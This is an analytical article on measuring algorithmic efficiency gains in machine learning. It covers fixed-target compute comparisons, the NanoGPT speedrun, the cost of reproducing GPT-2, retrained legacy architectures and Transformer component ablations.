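AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training images. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. The correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images, and they made this score the target. They counted the operations that fifteen newer networks, published up to 2019, needed to reach it. They trained most of these networks with the standard settings of PyTorch, a software library. The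 figures for EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the fifteen, came from its developers.

EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

A network can need fewer epochs or fewer operations per epoch, and the total gain is the product of the two reduction factors. The table gives both factors for each network that set a new low in total training operations.

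| Network | Total gain | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

GoogLeNet needed only 8 epochs, but each took 2.6 times as many operations as an AlexNet epoch. ShuffleNet, a design for mobile devices, owed more of its gain to using fewer operations per epoch. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target in 4 epochs, each with half as many operations as an AlexNet epoch. Rounding to whole epochs matters with so few, because needing a fifth would have made the gain a factor of about 35.

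Some networks that are much more accurate than AlexNet did badly on this test. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the target, and ResNet-50 reduced the compute by a factor of only 2.2. ResNet-50 is too large for such an easy target, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency roughly doubled. Part of the 44-fold gain therefore comes from choosing a network of the right size for the target.

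The gain also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30 instead of 44.

The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the usual schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. Many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and did not meaningfully change final accuracy. If the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halves every 16 months, a factor of 4 equals 32 months of progress.

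AlexNet kept its original schedule, so the newer networks received some tuning that it did not. Hernandez and Brown still thought their result was more likely to be too low than too high, because they tuned the newer networks very little for this target and their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original had.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated, without new training runs, a 61-fold gain in English-to-French translation over three years, which means the compute required halved about every six months. Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014, had used about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. The gain is therefore 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61. Since nobody retrained Seq2Seq,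 any compute its developers wasted counts as progress. The same calculation for GNMT, a later translation system, gives a 9-fold gain in one year.

### Easy and hard targets

The main objection to this design is that it doesn't test whether the old method could reach a new target. AlexNet had almost stopped improving by the end of its 90 epochs, so it might never reach EfficientNet-b0's accuracy, however long it trained.

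The 44-fold gain also leaves out any savings AlexNet made over its predecessors. Hernandez and Brown thought these could be a factor of 100 or more. They suggested extrapolating scaling laws for the old methods when training those methods at the necessary scale would cost too much.

The measured pace also depends on the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the full paper behind Epoch AI's decomposition of progress on ImageNet, estimated the halving time for five targets. The targets were levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%.

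| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time of required compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The halving times vary by a factor of more than ten, but nearly all of the variation comes from the hardest target. For targets between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4. In a similar earlier check, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for ResNet-50's accuracy, compared with 16 months for AlexNet's, which is an easier target.

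The tenfold variation is also a property of a fitted formula, because Erdil and Besiroglu did not train networks to these targets. Their formula is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and compute and data are multiples of the amounts AlexNet used. With a training set the size of ImageNet, these constants reproduce the first four halving times in the table to within about 3% for the period 2012 to 2022. They also explain the fifth, because accuracy cannot exceed σ(D) however large C becomes. This ceiling is about 86% in 2012 and just under 88% in 2022. No amount of compute can therefore reach a target of 88% at first, but once the ceiling rises past 88%, the required compute falls extremely fast.

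The tenfold figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary targets. The problem does occur for targets near the limit of what older methods can do, and estimates for those targets depend mostly on where the analyst thinks the limit lies.

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid choosing a target by fitting the formula to the published results of over a hundred image classifiers, each at the scale its developers chose. They left out later re-implementations, partly because they considered the reported results unreliable. In the fitted formula, a year of progress raises C by 0.159 and doubling the compute raises it by 0.107 (0.154 × ln 2), so a year of progress equals about one and a half doublings of compute. Resampling the data gave an average doubling time of about nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two results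 are compatible.

This avoids having to choose a target, but only by assuming that a year of progress multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. It also brings back the selection problem, because developers again chose how much compute to use. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data, but predicting how an old network would perform with a modern compute budget would require doing that.

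### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, applies the fixed-target design to language models. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to train a small model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The starting point is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

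Contestants optimise every entry for this target, whereas Hernandez and Brown mostly used standard settings. Contestants also publish their code and training times, so anyone can see how much each change contributed to the speedup. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. These contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

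Contestants can shorten training by reducing the number of operations or by making the chips perform them faster. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record from its code and logs. Operations fell almost as fast as training time. Everything else, including better use of the chips and less precise arithmetic, made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest up to that point. Changes to the architecture seem to have contributed most to the speedup.

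The factor of 1.1 looks low compared with the contest's own history. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes from 2025 that saved roughly 28 seconds, and classes about 9 of those seconds as engineering. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025. Thirteen of the records between 181 and 85 seconds appear to come purely from faster low-level code, faster communication between chips or newer versions of PyTorch, and their gains multiply to about 1.18. Gundlach's factor of 1.1 is a net effect, so it and the 1.18 can both be right if other changes cut the number of operations but made the chips run less efficiently. Either factor is small compared with a 31-fold speedup.

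Gundlach's headline rate is a 1.61-fold gain in efficiency per year. The rate averages a total gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, even though the contest started in 2024. A 31-fold speedup over the contest's 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year.

METR's classification of the records supports the longer period. Of the first 20 records, only one introduced an original idea, an optimiser called Muon. The others mostly applied techniques that researchers had developed since GPT-2. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the 31-fold speedup to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. The 6.5-fold rate therefore mostly measures how quickly contestants can combine known techniques. The 1.61-fold rate is closer to the pace at which the field produced those techniques, but it is faster than Gundlach's own ablation experiments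 imply for 2019 to 2023.

A related track counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change only the optimiser. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran AI agents on this task, reports that the human record by August 2026 was 2,600 steps, against a baseline of 3,290. This is only about a 1.27-fold gain, so the contest's large total speedup depends on combining changes to many parts of the training recipe.

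### What it costs to reproduce GPT-2

The speedrun starts from software that was already fast in 2024, so it doesn't measure any earlier gains in how well developers used their chips. Cost comparisons can include those gains, but they combine the effects of several causes. Hernandez and Brown gave an early example from DawnBench, a contest to train image classifiers cheaply. Entrants cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the best architectures had reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of only about 10.

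For language models, Gundlach compared the original training of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with Karpathy's reproduction. OpenAI's run in 2019 would have cost about $43,000 to $50,000 at public prices, and Karpathy's in 2024 cost $672. Gundlach estimated that hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation and that Karpathy had used about a third as many operations. Together, these changes would reduce the original cost to roughly $1,400 to $1,700, and better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5.

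This remainder is very uncertain. OpenAI did not report how many times it passed over its training text. Gundlach assumed 10 passes, but figures from other sources range from 12 to 100, and with 20 the remainder falls below one. Gundlach's hardware estimate also uses a peak speed that the H100 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic only with a special mode for sparse matrices. Ordinary training runs at no more than half that speed, and correcting for this would roughly double the remainder.

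METR reports a much larger total from Whitfill, who estimated a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware. METR compares this with a figure of about 75 from Gundlach, but that seems to be the ratio of $50,000 to $672, which includes cheaper hardware and ends in 2024. The two analysts nearly agree on how fast the number of operations needed has fallen, at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate gives a factor of 27 to 41, so running the operations faster accounts for the remaining factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total. That total includes the gain from switching to 16-bit numbers, whereas Gundlach's method counts most of that gain as part of the chips' peak speed, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

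Karpathy has since reduced the cost further with his nanochat project, which borrowed many changes from the speedrun. In January 2026, he announced that nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is 600 times cheaper than in 2019, which means the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year.

The nanochat documentation on Mintlify gives 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for a run of this length, so the drop in operations can be separated from the drop in cost. The estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 assumes 20 passes over its training text, and Gundlach's figure of 10 passes would halve it. Nanochat therefore needed 22 to 44 times fewer operations than GPT-2, a reduction of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year over seven years. The remaining 14- to 27-fold drop in cost comes mostly from cheaper hardware.

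Part of nanochat's gain in operations comes from better training text, whereas the speedrun holds the text fixed. Gundlach estimated the effect of the text from earlier reproductions of GPT-2 that used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 with about a third to a quarter of the tokens the original had processed, and the smallest with about a tenth. Much of the reduction came from avoiding repeated passes over the same text. Gundlach estimated the effect of text quality alone at 2- to 4-fold.

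Gundlach multiplies the speedrun's 30-fold gain by the 10-fold gain for the smallest GPT-2 to get a rough total of 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. The same multiplication for the largest GPT-2 gives 90- to 120-fold, at least twice what nanochat achieved. The comparison is loose, because nanochat was not meant to include every trick from the speedrun and uses a different measure of performance. But it suggests that gains from separate experiments may not multiply in full when a developer combines them in a larger model.

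### Tricks that work at only one size

A contest with one fixed target rewards any change that helps at that target, even if it doesn't help at other model sizes. A particular learning rate adjustment, for example, may help a network of 124 million parameters and do nothing for one slightly larger or smaller. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work in larger models. Gundlach distinguishes these from improvements whose value rises or falls steadily with scale.

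The evidence from larger models is fairly reassuring for the records up to early 2026. The speedrun's second track starts from a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and has a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach found similar gains on both tracks. Most of the gain on the larger track came in a single step, when a contestant scaled up the methods from the smaller one, so the second track mainly tests whether those methods transfer. Training curves from the contest's code repository extend the comparison to 1.5 billion parameters, where the gain is similar but slightly smaller. Muon has also been used in much larger models. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese language models, adopted it.

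For these changes, the compute-equivalent gain looks close to constant over a twelvefold range of model sizes. This result provides little evidence about the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers, because the contest started with a Transformer.

The contest record has fallen further since Gundlach's analysis. By autumn 2026 it was 67.6 seconds, and a single entry then cut it to 39.9 seconds by combining a new set of optimisers, lower-precision arithmetic, a shallower network and a large table of short word sequences. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, a 400-fold speedup from the original 45 minutes. Spreading the speedup over seven years, as Gundlach did, would give an annual rate of 1.8-fold at 39.9 seconds and 2.4-fold at 6.7 seconds.

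The last step probably does not belong in the same series. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens followed each short sequence. During training and testing, the network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most on passages that also appear in the table's source text. On extracts from *Moby-Dick* and other passages that appear there one to five times, a network without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

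The network most likely never trained on those passages, because it processes far less text than the table covers. Earlier records made better use of limited training text, while this one gives the network access to much more text through a lookup that takes little compute. Training time is also a poor guide to training compute when ordinary processors do much of the computation. Gundlach had recommended that analysts track operations and tokens instead of seconds as the runs became shorter. A larger network trained on more text may already have learned many of the phrases in the table, in which case the hints would help it less. Training the hinted model at 1.5 billion parameters would test this.

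## Retraining old architectures with modern training methods

Fixed-target experiments measure the combined effect of changes in architecture and training method. EfficientNet-b0 differs from AlexNet in both, and Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain includes both changes. An experimenter can separate them by keeping an old architecture and changing only the training method, meaning the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, loss function and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from memorising its training data). Old architectures usually improve a lot when retrained this way, so part of what looks like architectural progress is better training that the old architectures could also have used.

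### A digit-recognition network from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy retrained a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 small images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

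He then updated the training method step by step while keeping the network the same size. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training method | Passes through the images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 method | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 87 |
| Modern optimiser (AdamW) | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
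| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Errors fell by about 60%, while training time rose almost fourfold. Extra compute alone does not explain the gain, because Karpathy found that more passes with the original method barely helped. The activation function is, strictly speaking, part of the architecture, but changing it alone made little difference. He also tried a tiny vision Transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the old design, and it did worse.

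Training on about seven times as many images also helped, with the old method making 54 errors and the new one 24. The test set is so small that the new method's drop from 32 errors to 24 could be chance. Karpathy also appears to have judged his changes on the test images, which would somewhat exaggerate the gain.

### Retuned LSTMs

By 2017, several newer recurrent networks seemed to have overtaken the LSTM in language modelling. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the new designs were better or just better tuned. They compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network and with NAS, a design found by automated search over thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, dropout rates and a few other settings for each architecture, and needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

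The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank test text. The retuned networks all have 24 million parameters.

| Architecture | Best earlier result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (with 54 million parameters) | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was larger than chance variation between runs, so the new ranking is fairly secure. The LSTM also won on WikiText-2, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the recurrent highway network. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017), a parallel study, reported 57.3 and 65.8 on the same two texts with a standard LSTM.

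The newer designs gained less from retuning, probably because their developers had already tuned them while inventing them. Melis and colleagues call such tuning "nearly unavoidable". It biases the historical record in favor of newer architectures, since developers compare their own well-tuned design with an older one that may not be well tuned.

A 2014 LSTM of the same size had a perplexity of 78.4. The improvement to 58.3 took three years and lowered the loss by 0.30, about as much as expected at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. A model fitted to publication dates would count this as ordinary algorithmic progress, although the recurrent cell was still an LSTM. About five points of the improvement came from using one table of word representations for both input and output, which researchers had proposed in 2016, rather than from better settings.

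Two results limit how far this generalises. On Enwik8, a larger dataset of Wikipedia text, the retuned LSTM reached 1.30 bits per character and did not beat the earlier record of 1.27, probably because Melis and colleagues trained it for only about a tenth as long as the record holders. Much of the gain on the smaller datasets came from dropout, which did not help the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained on web text.

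### Splitting the gain of a ResNet

ResNets are image classifiers from 2015 whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-200 on ImageNet from 79.0% to 83.4% one change at a time, which shows how much each change added.

| Change, in the order added | Effect (percentage points) | Accuracy |
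|---|---|---|
| Original training method | | 79.0% |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | +0.3 | 79.3% |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | −0.5 | 78.8% |
| Averaging parameters over the course of training | +0.3 | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing (less certain target answers) | +1.3 | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers) | +0.2 | 80.6% |
| RandAugment (random distortions of the images) | +0.4 | 81.0% |
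| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7% |
| Weaker weight decay (the pull of parameters towards zero) | +1.5 | 82.2% |
| Architecture: squeeze-and-excitation | +0.7 | 82.9% |
| Architecture: ResNet-D | +0.5 | 83.4% |

Training methods contributed 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or 73%, and the two architectural changes contributed 1.2. Bello and colleagues found a similar split for a video classifier, where better training contributed 4.0 of the 4.8 points.

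The training share includes the effect of nearly four times as much compute, because the network trained for 350 epochs instead of 90. But the longer run lowered accuracy until the new regularisation was added. Only the new training method could make use of the extra compute, so the gain from it grew with compute. Training methods, like architecture, can therefore produce gains that depend on scale, at least when the dataset is fixed and a network can memorise it.

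The total gain is more reliable than the gains from individual steps. Weaker weight decay added 1.5 points in this sequence but only 0.2 in a separate experiment with nearly the same combination of techniques. The order also matters, because Bello and colleagues added the architectural changes last, and those changes might have added more or less with the original training method.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and looked for the best way to train it. The model's original accuracy was 75.3%, and the standard PyTorch version reached 76.1%. Training for 600 epochs with modern methods raised accuracy to 80.4%. A shorter run, with 100 epochs on smaller images, reached 78.1%. Operations per image are roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so this run used a little over half the original training compute and scored 2.8 points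 above the original result.

Wightman and colleagues also used their training methods on other architectures, which exposes some misleading comparisons. ResNet-50-D, a slightly modified ResNet-50, had a published accuracy of 79.3%, 3.2 points above the standard ResNet-50. When they trained both in the same way, the difference was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Most of the apparent gain came from better training methods introduced together with ResNet-D.

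Architecture still matters in these results. In published figures, EfficientNet-B0 slightly outperforms ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the operations per image. When both are trained for 600 epochs with the same modern methods, ResNet-50 does much better than EfficientNet-B0 and ties with the larger EfficientNet-B2, which uses about a quarter of ResNet-50's operations. EfficientNet's efficiency advantage therefore shrinks from roughly tenfold to fourfold. The fourfold figure may be too low, because Wightman and colleagues had tuned the training for ResNet-50.

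The share of improvement that comes from training also varies, and is not always three-quarters. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designed networks for six tasks. Tuning only the training of its first design helped on every task, but changing the architecture helped far more on five of them. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) attributes 81% of an improvement on ordinary language to architecture. On text strings that encode molecules, tuning alone did better than tuning plus architecture search. The starting point probably explains part of the contrast with ResNet-200, since Bello and colleagues began with a dated training method that left a lot of room for improvement.

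### LSTMs inside modern networks

Recent work has returned to recurrent networks at much larger scale, though it usually changes more than the training. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the LSTM and its simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), with about 7 billion parameters. They treated all the steps as one system of equations and solved it in parallel by repeated approximation, which was up to 665 times faster than processing the text one token at a time.

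Danieli and colleagues' LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and their GRU 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer of similar size and 8.62 for Mamba2, a recent recurrent design. To reduce the computation needed to solve the equations, they changed the original LSTM and GRU designs by removing the connections that let different parts of the recurrent state influence each other within a layer. They also placed the simplified cells in a modern Transformer's framework and added components from Mamba. The experiment therefore shows that a language model may lose little when a recurrent cell replaces attention, the Transformer's mechanism for drawing on earlier positions, but not what an LSTM from 2017 would have achieved with 7 billion parameters.

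*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included an ordinary GRU in a similar comparison. All the networks trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. With 410 million parameters, the GRU had a perplexity of 25.80 on Wikipedia text, against 23.32 for a Transformer. In larger networks with 7 billion parameters, of which only 1.1 billion are active for any one token, the GRU was slightly ahead, at 14.80 against 14.94 for the Transformer.

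If the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute, its lead should have grown with model size. It didn't, but this is weak evidence because Mishra and colleagues tested only two sizes and used one learning rate for every architecture at both. Average loss also does not show how poorly the older designs find a fact in a long text. On tasks that require this, simple recurrent networks scored about 20 points below modern recurrent ones, which trail Transformers.

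The largest study of this kind concerns the xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM that stores its running summary in a matrix and can train in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs of xLSTMs and Transformers, with up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget compared. In one set of runs with 22 tokens per parameter, loss scaled with training compute C as C^(−0.047) for the xLSTM and C^(−0.050) for the Transformer.

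These curves are nearly parallel, so the compute-equivalent gain between the two designs is close to constant. Small errors in the exponents still matter, because the difference between them, taken literally, would cut the xLSTM's advantage almost in half over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Beck and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the xLSTM using less compute to process long texts, which leaves more for a larger network. Several of them work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, and they adapted the training method for both architectures from one designed for the xLSTM.

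### Tuning and hindsight

Using the same training method for two architectures can still favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues showed this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size. They tuned one training method for each architecture, using the same number of epochs and batch size, and then tested both architectures with both methods on ImageNet.

| Architecture | Training tuned for ResNet-50 | Training tuned for DeiT-S |
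|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each architecture is more accurate than the other when both are trained with its own method. When each is trained with its own method, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. Accuracy typically varies by about 0.1 points between repeated runs, so the change in ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a backtest, the two methods also come from different dates, so the experimenter has to decide how much later knowledge to apply to the older one, and that decision changes what the comparison measures.

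| Training of the old architecture | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original settings | How much have results improved over what developers achieved at the time? |
| Thorough tuning, with only the techniques of the time | What could a well-funded team have achieved at the time? |
| Thorough tuning, with every technique known today | How much does the new architecture add now? |

A progress model frozen at some date predicts what the methods of that date would do with more compute. A reasonable way to test it is usually to retune settings such as the learning rate but leave out later inventions. The original settings are a poor choice at a much larger scale, because nobody had tried them there.

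The ResNet-200 experiment shows that this rule still allows a lot of hindsight. Researchers had published label smoothing, stochastic depth, dropout and the smoother learning-rate schedule by 2016, the year ResNet-200 appeared. RandAugment, from 2019, added only 0.4 points. A team in 2016 could have used most of the improved training method, but did not yet know which combination would work. That knowledge is progress because it reduces the compute developers need, but the rule does not exclude it because it is not an invention. The fairest approach is to report the gain under more than one of the three treatments.

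Published baselines are especially risky because they can understate how accurate an old network is when retrained. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares the stored accuracies of image classifiers with their accuracies after retraining. For the four networks its method had selected, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low. After retraining, one apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. The larger the apparent gain, the more the stored baseline tended to understate the old network's accuracy. The same selection could affect the research literature, because a weak baseline makes a new architecture more likely to look impressive and attract attention.

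Giving both architectures the same number of tuning trials removes the advantage the new one gets when its developers search harder. Gundlach and colleagues partly did this by tuning the learning rate in the same way for LSTMs and Transformers. But even with equal trials, Transformers still have a head start from years of earlier tuning.

The same number of trials also covers less of the search space for an architecture with more settings. Melis and colleagues found that most settings near the best ones came within 3.0 perplexity points of the best result. The retuned LSTM beat NAS by only 1.4 points on Penn Treebank, so a coarse search could have reversed the ranking. Trying five values for each of six settings would take 15,625 trials (the paper gives nearly 8,000, apparently an arithmetic error). Such a search is feasible only for small networks, whose best settings may not suit large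 ones.

*ArchSpace* (2026), a framework for testing new language-model architectures, compares each new architecture with its baseline on the same text at five compute budgets. It offers three versions of the comparison, which differ in whether the new architecture reuses the baseline's model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size. A backtest could do the same for an old architecture, but it would need more training runs.

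## Removing modern components from a Transformer

A present-day Transformer differs from the 2017 original in several small parts. Researchers can estimate what each part contributes by putting the old version back, which is called an ablation. Gundlach and colleagues ran a set of ablations to find out how much of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues they could trace to particular inventions. They first published the work in November 2025 and have since revised it.

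### One component at a time

Their network had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the estimate for GPT-2. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, tried at least three learning rates for each variant, and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this loss because it was the lowest every variant could reach. It is an easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

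| Component | What it does | Change from old to modern | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how units respond to their input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Placement of normalisation | Keeps signals at a steady size | After each layer to before it | 1.87-fold |
| Type of normalisation | As above, with a simpler formula | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
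| Optimiser | Adjusts the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size during training | Inverse square root to cosine | Under 1.05-fold |

The gain from replacing SGD (stochastic gradient descent) with AdamW depends on how well SGD is tuned. SGD uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step size for each. Earlier studies found SGD notably worse for Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues used settings, including a small batch size, from a 2025 study that had nearly closed the gap.

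Rotary encoding rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle set by the token's position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text, and they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. They cite other estimates of the gain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 1.7-fold.

The network's small size also limits what these figures can show. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the token embeddings probably take up about 90% of the parameters. The activation function, position encoding and normalisation all act in the layers that hold the remaining 10%.

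### Do the gains hold in other networks?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a plain version of GPT-2 instead of removing them from a modern model. They trained every network for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each modified network needed to match the baseline's final loss. Besides normalisation and rotary encoding, they tested three changes to attention. FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention while moving less data on the chip, multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of its calculations, and sparse attention restricts each position to some of the earlier ones.

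| Component added | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three components as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the co-authors, gives the combined gain as about 3.5-fold, the figure for the smaller network. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to extrapolate a gain from one small network.

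The gains reported for multi-query and sparse attention at 110 million parameters look wrong. Both networks finished with a lower loss (3.535 and 3.418) than the baseline (3.542), so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful as the network grew.

Rotary encoding and SwiGLU are also unusual because they lasted. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and trained each on the same text with nearly identical settings, mostly at about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly minor changes, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or modifications first developed in the same codebase.

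Narang and colleagues considered whether they had implemented or tuned the modifications badly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied found it correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.27, still above the ordinary Transformer's 2.18.

SwiGLU and RMSNorm were among the changes that helped. The baseline's loss fell from 2.182 one-eighth of the way through training to 1.838 at the end. At that rate, SwiGLU's advantage of 0.049 is equivalent to about 1.35 times the compute, and RMSNorm's 0.017 to about 1.1 times. Gundlach and colleagues found 1.17 and 1.09 in the much smaller network. The comparison is rough, but these two small gains seem to hold after a sixtyfold increase in parameters.

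A 2026 update by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found much the same pattern among newer ones. They tested 19 modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored each by its average accuracy on 12 tests. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%. After they corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant. They did not tune the settings for each modification, which puts designs that need different settings at a disadvantage.

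The number of published improvements is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress. Multiplying together the gains that inventors report would overestimate progress, even if each inventor had measured correctly in their own setting.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Models of algorithmic progress usually multiply separate gains, so a twofold and a threefold improvement together count as a sixfold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with a "Retro" Transformer that reverts the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that it needs 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much.

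For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. This gap largely repeats the previous finding, because nearly all of it comes from the four components. Dividing either figure by the corresponding gain from those components leaves a factor of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer.

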